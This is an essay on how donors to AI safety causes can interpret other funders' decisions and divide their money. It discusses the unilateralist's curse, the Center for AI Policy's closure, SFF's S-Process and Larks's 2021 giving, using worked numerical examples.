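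*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can start something that affects everyone. The most optimistic person is the one who acts, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

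Suppose that *N* people each estimate an initiative's true value *V*\*, with independent random errors, and that each acts if their own estimate is above zero. The chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that a person's error is below x. Let the true value be −1, so that nobody should act, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would act 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. A harmful project that can approach ten funders simply has ten chances to find one who overrates it.

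Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their information and reasoning, though some may still disagree afterwards. Each can also assume that their own estimate is the highest and therefore lower it, as a careful bidder does at an auction. In a version of the model where true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing rules or holding a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can follow the same approach by acting only if they believe that a majority would agree.

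The problem reverses when any one person can block an initiative, because the most pessimistic person then decides. This can happen to a grantee that refuses to take more than a third of its budget from any one funder. It needs at least three funders, so if only three are interested, any of them can block it by declining.

Deference can also prevent good actions. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection, but reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back, so a general rule of deference would slow progress even more. One reader added that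 if 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, a majority vote mostly counts the guru's opinion many times over.

That is a serious worry in AI safety, where Coefficient gives far more than anyone else and many smaller funders know its staff. If they all deferred to it, nobody would correct its mistakes. If JueYan Zhang had taken Coefficient's slowness to expand technical safety research as a sign that more of it wasn't worth funding, some of the work Zhang's fund supported would have had to wait.

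Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a way to decide when deference is worthwhile. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the danger. The curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, where nobody may catch the mistake in time. Armstrong puts future AI in all three groups, but that doesn't make every AI safety grant dangerous. Other researchers can ignore a bad paper that came from a stipend for studying neural networks, while a campaign that angers a Senate committee is much harder to undo.

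Suppose a good project is worth 100 units and a bad one does 20 units of harm. If a donor likes a project that three funders have independently rejected, its expected value is about −3, compared with about +48 if rules barred all three from funding it. A donor who backs a project that other funders consider merely weak risks only the money. If they think it would do harm, the donor should find out why before paying, and give the money elsewhere if there is no good answer to their objection.

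### When a funder's approval puts a donor off

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, the private donor Michael Dickens wrote that, as a rule of thumb, he did not want to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. His reason was that he thought it 80% likely that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy, not that its grantees had enough money. In his view, it preferred groups that behaved respectably and played down the risk of extinction, and it did not want to fund groups that worked against AI companies.

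A commenter thought someone might reasonably ignore Open Philanthropy's judgement, but found it bizarre to treat its support as a strong reason not to donate. The commenter quoted the saying "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence", and would have had more sympathy for an argument that Open Philanthropy's grantees were less neglected.

The commenter is right about ordinary bad judgement. If a funder chooses no better than chance, its approval is no evidence either way about a project's quality. Approval is a bad sign only if the funder supports good projects less often than bad ones, which requires a consistent preference for the wrong things.

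Dickens replied that this was roughly what he believed. Suppose 30% of policy groups follow the strategy he favours, and a funder supports 5% of those groups and 30% of the rest. Only about 7% of the groups it supports would follow his strategy, so its support would be strong evidence against a group. But among the groups it doesn't support, the share would rise only from 30% to 37%, because it turns down most groups whatever their strategy. So even for a donor who shares Dickens's premises, a refusal is only weak evidence in a group's favour.

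Dickens also said that Open Philanthropy's choices had not really affected his decision, because he had looked at what the groups were doing. A donor who knows a group's strategy doesn't need to infer it from the group's funders. He called those choices weak to moderate evidence, and the commenter accepted that his position was reasonable given his premises. His rule wasn't strict, since MIRI was one of his top candidates despite having received millions from Open Philanthropy. That money was for technical research, however, before MIRI moved to advocacy in 2024.

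Dickens's premises are open to dispute. lukeprog of Open Philanthropy wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". A colleague also listed examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising AI companies, although a few people on the list were neither staff nor grantees. But people can criticise a company without opposing it, and Dickens wanted groups that did both. lukeprog added that staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and did not decide by majority vote, so a refusal from Open Philanthropy may reflect the opinion of only one or two people.

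### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied Congress for strict laws on the most advanced AI systems. It closed in 2025 after several funders turned it down, and people disagreed about whether the funders had been right.

The launch announcement for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) named Thomas Larsen as chief executive and listed Lightspeed Grants and private donors as its first funders. Green-Lowe, who later ran the group, reports that it began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Much of that team soon left, including Larsen in spring 2024, and CAIP did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025.

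With 30 days of money left, Green-Lowe appealed to the public. CAIP had held 406 meetings in Congress, and three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills became law. It had also written its own bill, which would require outside audits of advanced AI systems and let a new government office block unsafe ones. Green-Lowe argued that no other organisation combined the freedom to lobby, a focus on Congress, a public call for rules binding on every American developer and a network of volunteers. Dickens, who had praised the bill in 2024, gave $10,000. Another reader reasoned that the funders could also see this strong case and still weren't funding CAIP.

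| Funder | Response to CAIP | What a donor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Praised its policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and set a very high bar for 501(c)(4) groups | A judgement made after months of contact, though tax rules affected the bar |
| Longview | Called its work good, but had better opportunities than its donors could fund | It ranked lower than others, for reasons Longview did not give |
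| SFF | Gave money early on, but some recommenders later preferred other groups | At least one relied mainly on the opinions of people in Washington |
| LTFF | Sent a standard rejection in March 2024 | Very little |
| Macroscopic | Declined after asking some advisers | Very little |

CAIP's director blamed funders' habits. By the director's count, people with research backgrounds outnumbered political advocates four to one on the main funders' AI safety teams, and hardly anyone on those teams had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. Staff with research backgrounds might favour research because they understand it better. The director had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services that used published scoring. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and three for getting its clients health insurance. CAIP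 never received a score or a target to aim for.

One grantmaker feared that published targets would encourage groups to fill their calendars with pointless meetings. The director replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. Open Philanthropy published criteria, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighed them "holistically". Scores would have shown how much CAIP's tax status and lobbying record each counted against it, though they might not have changed the decision.

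There is also good evidence that the funders had considered CAIP seriously and found real faults. Open Philanthropy gave a specific reply and acknowledged that CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first thought. CAIP's director said that an LTFF manager who had worked there until early 2024 was disappointed with its results, though that manager also doubted advocacy in general. A former CAIP employee set out to blame funders' attitudes to advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own failings after several people who knew the funders said these mattered more. The most common criticism was that CAIP had hired too fast and put people in jobs that did not suit them.

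The refusals may not all have been independent, because several may have rested on Larsen's departure. One reader guessed that it had put funders off, and the director thought they had relied on it far too heavily. SFF's early support counts in CAIP's favour, but SFF gave it before CAIP had much of a record to judge.

Funders may have been biased against advocacy and still been right about CAIP. A general bias would make all advocacy groups look worse than they are, so it can't explain why Open Philanthropy and some SFF recommenders preferred other advocacy groups to CAIP. A donor who thought advocacy was short of money had good reason to look first at the groups they preferred. The case for CAIP was strongest for someone like Dickens, who wanted a group that would talk openly about extinction and ask for strict laws, and who saw few alternatives.

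### What a donor can ask

An applicant can answer some of these questions, and the funders who declined can answer the rest.

- **Which funders have you asked, and may I see their replies?** An applicant who hides a refusal may be hiding the reason too. A form letter is weak evidence, and a long reply may show which facts the funder had wrong.
- **Has anyone funded you before and then stopped?** A former funder has seen the work, so its decision to leave usually means more than a stranger's refusal.
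- **Did anyone at your organisation investigate this project, and for how long?** If the application sat in a queue, the donor can ignore the lack of a grant.
- **Would you have paid if you had more money, or if the group had a different legal form?** If so, the refusal says little about the project's quality.
- **Whose opinion did you rely on?** If three funders all name the same person, the donor should count one judgement and try to speak to that person.
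- **Would you be unhappy if I funded it?** A funder who won't criticise an applicant in writing may still answer this. "No, it just wasn't good enough for us" leaves the donor free to disagree, while "yes" calls for a longer conversation before any money moves.

Donors should also ask themselves what they know that the other funders did not. A good answer is that they have worked with the founder for a year, not just that they read the same proposal and liked it more.

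## Weighing organisations with special access against well-supported ones

A donor may believe that a small group reaches people nobody else does and that other funders have overlooked it. The donor still has to decide how much to give it, because a larger, well-supported organisation may also have good uses for the money. Often the donor should split the money between them.

### Dividing $300,000

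Suppose a donor has $300,000 to give in tranches of $100,000. A well-supported research group would do 10 units of good with each tranche, because it can keep hiring people of the same standard. A small group that recruits hospital doctors into AI safety would do 14 units with its first tranche, 9 with its second and 5 with its third, because it would soon run out of interested doctors.

| How the donor splits the money | Total if nobody else would fund the large group | Total if somebody else would, half the time |
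|---|---|---|
| All three tranches to the large group | 30 | 24 |
| One to the small group, two to the large | **34** | 30 |
| Two to the small group, one to the large | 33 | **31** |
| All three to the small group | 28 | 28 |

If nobody else would fund the large group, the small one should get only one tranche. That tranche does more good than anything the large group would do (14 against 10), but a second would do less (9).

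The last column allows for displacement. It includes a 50% chance that another funder would have filled the large group's gap anyway, and that funder would do 6 units of good with the money it saves. A tranche for the large group then adds only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so the small group's second tranche becomes the better choice. The same is true whenever the chance of other funding for the large group is above a quarter. The small group's third tranche is never worth funding, because a gift to the large group would free up money worth 6 elsewhere even if another funder were certain to cover the large group's needs.

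The donor should also ask whether another funder would cover the small group's needs, which is easy to forget after discounting the famous organisation for displacement. If another funder would do so half the time here too, the small group's first two tranches add 10 and 7.5, and it goes back to getting one tranche.

In both columns the two mixed splits are only 1 unit apart, and backing a single group is worse than either. A donor who is unsure of the numbers therefore risks little by splitting the money.

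Over three tranches the small group averages 9.3 and the large one 10, so a donor who ranked them by average would give everything to the large group and get 30 instead of 34. Past results can be even more misleading than these averages. Organisations tend to carry out their best ideas first, so an impressive record may come from work that earlier donors paid for.

A strong organisation may have little use for more money. When Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed possible grantees in 2025, he had high confidence in the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but listed its need for funding as "None Right Now". Todd thought that the training programme MATS had a strong record but that adding more places would probably bring diminishing returns. Conversely, a group that has achieved little with its past funding may make good use of its next grant, for instance if it has spent two years getting to know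 officials and can now start training them.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks its recommenders for curves like the 14, 9 and 5 in the example. It calls the procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), it works like this:

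1. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
3. The financier, Jaan Tallinn, draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct more of the money.
4. Software uses all the curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and works out an amount for each applicant.
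5. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

Delegating money to individuals gives different results from averaging their opinions. Suppose two recommenders control $100,000 each. One values a tranche for a lobbying group at 12 and a tranche for a research group at 8, and the other values them at 2 and 9. A committee that averaged these values would score the lobbying group at 7 and the research group at 8.5. It would fund the research group first, and would fund the lobbying group next only if the research group's second tranche were worth less than 7. If each recommender instead funds their own favourite, both groups get $100,000.

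This helps unusual applicants, since one recommender who understands their work may be enough. It also lets the most optimistic recommender win funding for an application that everyone else thinks is poor. Tallinn's curves limit the harm, because no recommender controls the whole budget.

In 2025, SFF had a main track of six recommenders and two tracks of three recommenders each, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got a recommendation of $1.6 million, 97% of it from the freedom track. About a third of the recommendations SFF listed came entirely from one track.

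SFF also included an artificial recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. It directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the money, and favoured a different kind of group. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a technical research non-profit, and more than half of the money for GovAI, but nothing for MIRI.

SFF describes no separate step for estimating displacement, so recommenders have to allow for it when they draw their curves. In 2025, applicants could choose to receive some of their money as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if outside donors give too. The software raised those applicants' evaluations to reflect the extra outside money. This is the only adjustment for other donors' giving that SFF describes, and it is too generous if those donors would otherwise have supported something just as good. Pledges made up about $9.7 million of the recommendations,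 including $1.4 million of MIRI's $1.6 million.

### What SFF funded, and what it nearly funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) exceeded its funding estimates in both 2024 and 2025. Todd, one of twelve recommenders in the 2024 round (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024), reports that SFF allocated over $19 million after planning for $5–15 million. In 2025 it recommended $34.3 million after estimating $10–20 million. Recommendations in the freedom track alone came to $14 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million, while those in the fairness track fell slightly short of the estimate.

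Overspending like this can be sensible, because a funder that sticks to the same budget every year will turn away better projects in a good year than it funds in a bad one. An earlier round, which ran alongside the Lightspeed Grants programme, recommended only $9.2 million, at the low end of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also publishes what it would have done with more money. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, staff simulated an extra $5 million and $10 million. Todd calls the list a source of ideas but says it "isn't super reliable", because the recommenders had put less effort into the part of their curves covering the extra money. Todd would have liked SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to get $1 million in that round instead of $250,000. Todd also estimated that organisations Good Ventures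 avoided had to meet a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) covers two amounts of extra funding, $5 million and $15 million. These are five of the larger recipients.

| Recipient | From the first extra $5 million | From the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $170,000 |
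| Manifold for Charity (runs Manifund) | $580,000 | $200,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $990,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $750,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $420,000 |

SecureBio resembles the small group in the example, since it narrowly missed one valuable tranche of funding and there was much less after it. METR is more like the large group, since it could use a lot of money for work slightly below SFF's bar. A donor with $500,000 might have done best to follow the first column, while one with several million should have looked at the second as well. Part of the difference between the columns, though, comes from a change in how SFF shared money among the recommenders after the first $5 million.

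The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. Of this, $14–28 million is for the main round, which includes the freedom and fairness tracks and whose recommendations SFF expected to announce in September. The other $6–12 million is for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. So unless SFF overspends again, the main round will be smaller than the 2025 round, even though the headline figure is higher.

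The procedure depends on recommenders drawing accurate curves. Mowshowitz worked well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. Recommenders who are short of time may draw more accurate curves for organisations they already know, which would favour well-connected applicants over the obscure ones that the procedure could otherwise help.

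### Larks's decision in 2021

Larks, the donor who reviewed the field every year, had no panel of recommenders, but in 2021 tried to draw on other people's knowledge by asking each organisation which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was by far the most common answer. The next most common was a general suggestion to fund something that seemed underfunded.

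Larks took this as significant evidence for LTFF, but saw several problems with it. Organisations might have favoured names well known in the field. Some refused to answer, and those on friendly terms with Larks were probably more willing. Some might also have hoped for a grant from LTFF, though Larks thought each could expect only a tiny share of any extra money. Another possible reason for the result is that naming a fund lets an organisation avoid recommending a rival.

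Larks gave to LTFF that year, partly because many of the best research groups were companies or already well funded. GovAI, for example, had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years, and was not actively seeking donations. Other groups disclosed too little for a donor to evaluate them. LTFF's public reporting had been weak too, but Larks was satisfied with what it shared privately. Larks's second choice would probably have been the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university groups. Larks had many conflicts of interest and told readers not to treat the decision as a recommendation.

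Larks's decision to give to LTFF fits the allocation example well. Larks thought highly of the established research groups, but more funding for them would have achieved little. LTFF could find individual researchers whom Larks had no way of meeting, so the gift made use of special access that Larks lacked.

Larks hoped that LTFF would eventually have enough money for skilled researchers to make a career out of its grants, but that did not happen. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that LTFF paid $5.4 million to 141 grantees over those 11 months, an average of about $38,000, and accepted 19% of applications. Few people could have planned a career around such small and uncertain grants, and LTFF closed in 2026.

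A donor could repeat the survey today by sending a few dozen emails. It would work better if it asked about the next $100,000, since people asked "Whom would you fund?" may name the group they most admire. Larks also regretted not promising at the start to publish only totals, which might have persuaded more organisations to reply.

### The case for backing established organisations

Some funders think that a few organisations produce most of the important results and that donors should concentrate on those. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $68.5 million to AI work in 2021, of which $59 million went to two university centres, one at Georgetown and one at Berkeley.

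If results are this concentrated, grants to small groups usually disappoint. Suppose there are 20 small groups that a donor can't tell apart. One of them will do 200 units of good with $100,000, and each of the others will do 4. The average is about 14, as in the example. But a donor who picks three at random has an 85% chance of missing the exceptional one and getting only 12 units for $300,000, when the large group would have done 30 with the same money. The small groups still do more good on average. A donor who chooses on that basis should pool money with others to fund all 20, because someone who makes only three grants will probably see all of them do badly and may give up.

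Size matters too, because a group of 50 can survive the loss of its founder and some work is impossible on a small budget. Todd noted that METR's spending on computing power was growing very fast by the end of 2024. If the small group's 14 assumes that it doesn't collapse, the donor has to reduce that figure to account for the risk. The small group's first tranche is then the better grant only if the risk of collapse is below 43% when the large group's tranche adds 8, or below 29% when it adds the full 10.

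Some established organisations also have good uses for more money. Mowshowitz's top choice in 2025 was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. It cost about $3 million a year, and he believed it could use more than ten times as much and still get excellent results. He writes for LessWrong and has long known the people who run it, so he may be too optimistic.

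Small groups also take more of a funder's time per dollar. In the example, funding the small group's first tranche instead of the large group's gains 4 units. A grantmaker who spent the same week making a $2 million grant to the large group 2% more effective would gain as much. For a funder the size of Coefficient, this is a good reason to leave many small groups to others. It doesn't apply to a donor with $300,000, who has no $2 million grant to improve. By Ricardo's reasoning, such a donor should look at small groups even if Coefficient's staff would assess them better.

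The last argument is that support from a large funder can end suddenly. Todd reports that by early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including the online community around LessWrong and outreach to high schools. Lightcone faced a major shortfall, and Non-trivial, which works with high-school students, was $1 million short. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 was worse, because its charitable fund left non-profits without grants they were counting on. According to Transformer, some also had to return money they had already received.

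This risk can shift money towards a well-supported group. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the large group's main funder leaves, and that each $100,000 tranche would then save core work worth 30 units. If the funder stays, a tranche adds 8 units. The expected value of a tranche is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 10.2 units, which is more than the small group's second tranche would add.

The donor doesn't have to give the $100,000 in advance, though. They can promise it in case the main funder leaves, and still spend it elsewhere if the funder stays. Giving now is better when the group needs to show other donors that it has independent support, or when it would have to lay off staff before the donor could react.

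### A field that depends on one funder

Backing only established groups has a drawback that is hard to see in any single grant. Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety in early 2025, and many organisations got about 80% of their money from it. Todd called this "an extreme degree of centralisation". If Good Ventures misjudges a type of work, few other funders can afford to correct the mistake.

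It also discourages criticism. Larks observed in 2021 that nearly everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had received its money or might want to. Larks also looked up the first two groups of doctoral students in Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship and found that more than half appeared to have published nothing relevant to AI safety in three years. Open Philanthropy had not meant the fellowship to be only for safety research, but a donor deciding whether to copy it would want to know this.

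A small gift to a big organisation does little to reduce this dependence. If a group has a budget of $5 million and gets $4 million of it from Coefficient, another $100,000 lowers Coefficient's share from 80% to about 78%. Other donors would have to add $3 million, or replace $1.5 million of Coefficient's money, to bring the share down to 50%. The same $100,000 could cover a third of the budget of a small group that Coefficient has never funded, and help sustain work that doesn't depend on Coefficient's approval.

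The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money with advice from many recommenders. They change from round to round, so an applicant whom one panel disliked may do better with the next. Tallinn still chooses how far to trust each recommender, but the rotation makes a mistaken opinion about an organisation less likely to last.

Several funders can still stop giving at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth in AI, as AI company staff and the OpenAI Foundation obviously do. If AI shares crashed, a group with four such backers could lose all four. Even a modest donor whose money comes from property or a salary would protect the group against this in a way that a fifth AI investor would not.

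Independence has some value, but not enough to justify funding a weak group. It is best used to settle close decisions. In the allocation example, the small group's second tranche is within one unit of the large group's in either column, so a donor who places a modest value on independence could reasonably give the small group two tranches in both columns.

### If large new sums arrive

Money from the staff and founders of AI companies could change these calculations in 2027. Suppose it raises the chance that someone else would fill the large group's gap from 50% to 90%, and that new donors, if they can find and fund the small group, have a 70% chance of paying for its first tranche. The last column assumes that the extra money also uses up good projects elsewhere, so the money a gift frees is worth 4 units instead of 6.

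| What a $100,000 tranche adds | Before the new money | After it | After it, if freed money also does less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, well-supported group | 8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Small group that new donors find | 14 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Small group that new donors cannot fund | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The group in the last row might be a lobbying organisation that most foundations can't support, an evaluator that refuses gifts from AI company staff, or a group that no new donor has heard of yet. Its first tranche does no more good than before, but is now about three times as valuable as the large group's, up from 1.75 times. A donor who can fund such groups should therefore move more money towards them as the new sums arrive.

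Ordinary funding gaps can close quickly. METR would have received about $1.2 million of SFF's extra $15 million in 2025, more than any other group. In 2026 it announced $71 million in new commitments, nearly 60 times as much. So even a group that refuses gifts from AI company staff can move out of the last row if enough other donors take an interest. A donor still using SFF's 2025 list this winter could easily give to a group whose gap has already been filled.

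But more money has not yet closed the field's gaps overall. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were growing beyond what SFF could support. He wrote that everyone seemed eager to double their staff. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, but also thought that large alignment research programmes might one day absorb huge sums. Some of the new money will be slow to arrive, because donors can leave it in donor-advised funds. More than a third of these accounts in the United States make no grants in a given year.

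Special access to people may become more valuable in absolute terms as well. With plenty of money, the field can employ every good enough newcomer a programme brings in, when otherwise most might go without a salary. Mowshowitz gave low priority to training programmes in the 2025 round, but acknowledged that the wealth of AI company staff made it more exciting to expand the pool of people and projects. These programmes need funding early, because a course that starts after the money arrives will produce its first experienced researchers a year or more later.

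In the table, a gift to fill an ordinary gap does more before the new money arrives, since a tranche for the large group adds 8 now and 6.4 or less later. The right figure depends on when the group spends the money. If it already has a year's reserves in December 2026, a gift today pays for work at the end of 2027, so the later figures apply.

The possibility of a crash in AI shares is a reason to wait, since cash would be scarce afterwards. One commenter on Chen's questions reported that the AI model Claude put the chance of a drastic fall within two years at 10%, though the commenter would have guessed higher. Suppose that after a crash nobody else could fill the large group's gap, so a tranche there added the full 10. With a 10% chance of a crash, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6.4 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.8, still less than 8. Waiting would be better only if the chance were above about 44%. Another commenter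 suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, perhaps because AI would be advancing more slowly, which would make waiting even less attractive.

A donor who likes both kinds of small group but can make only one grant a year should usually start with the one that new donors are likely to find. Funding that group now and the restricted group next year gives 14 + 14 = 28, while the reverse order gives 14 + 8.4 = 22.4. The first order remains better unless waiting a year would reduce the restricted group's value by more than 40%, as might happen if a bill the group wants to change comes to a vote in March.

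Fast progress in AI makes delays more harmful. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, or might not. If there is a 20% chance that work done a year from now will come too late to matter, a year's delay lowers the restricted group's 14 to 11.2 and the other group's 8.4 to 6.7. The restricted group still ranks first, but a donor who can afford both grants this year should no longer spread them over two years.
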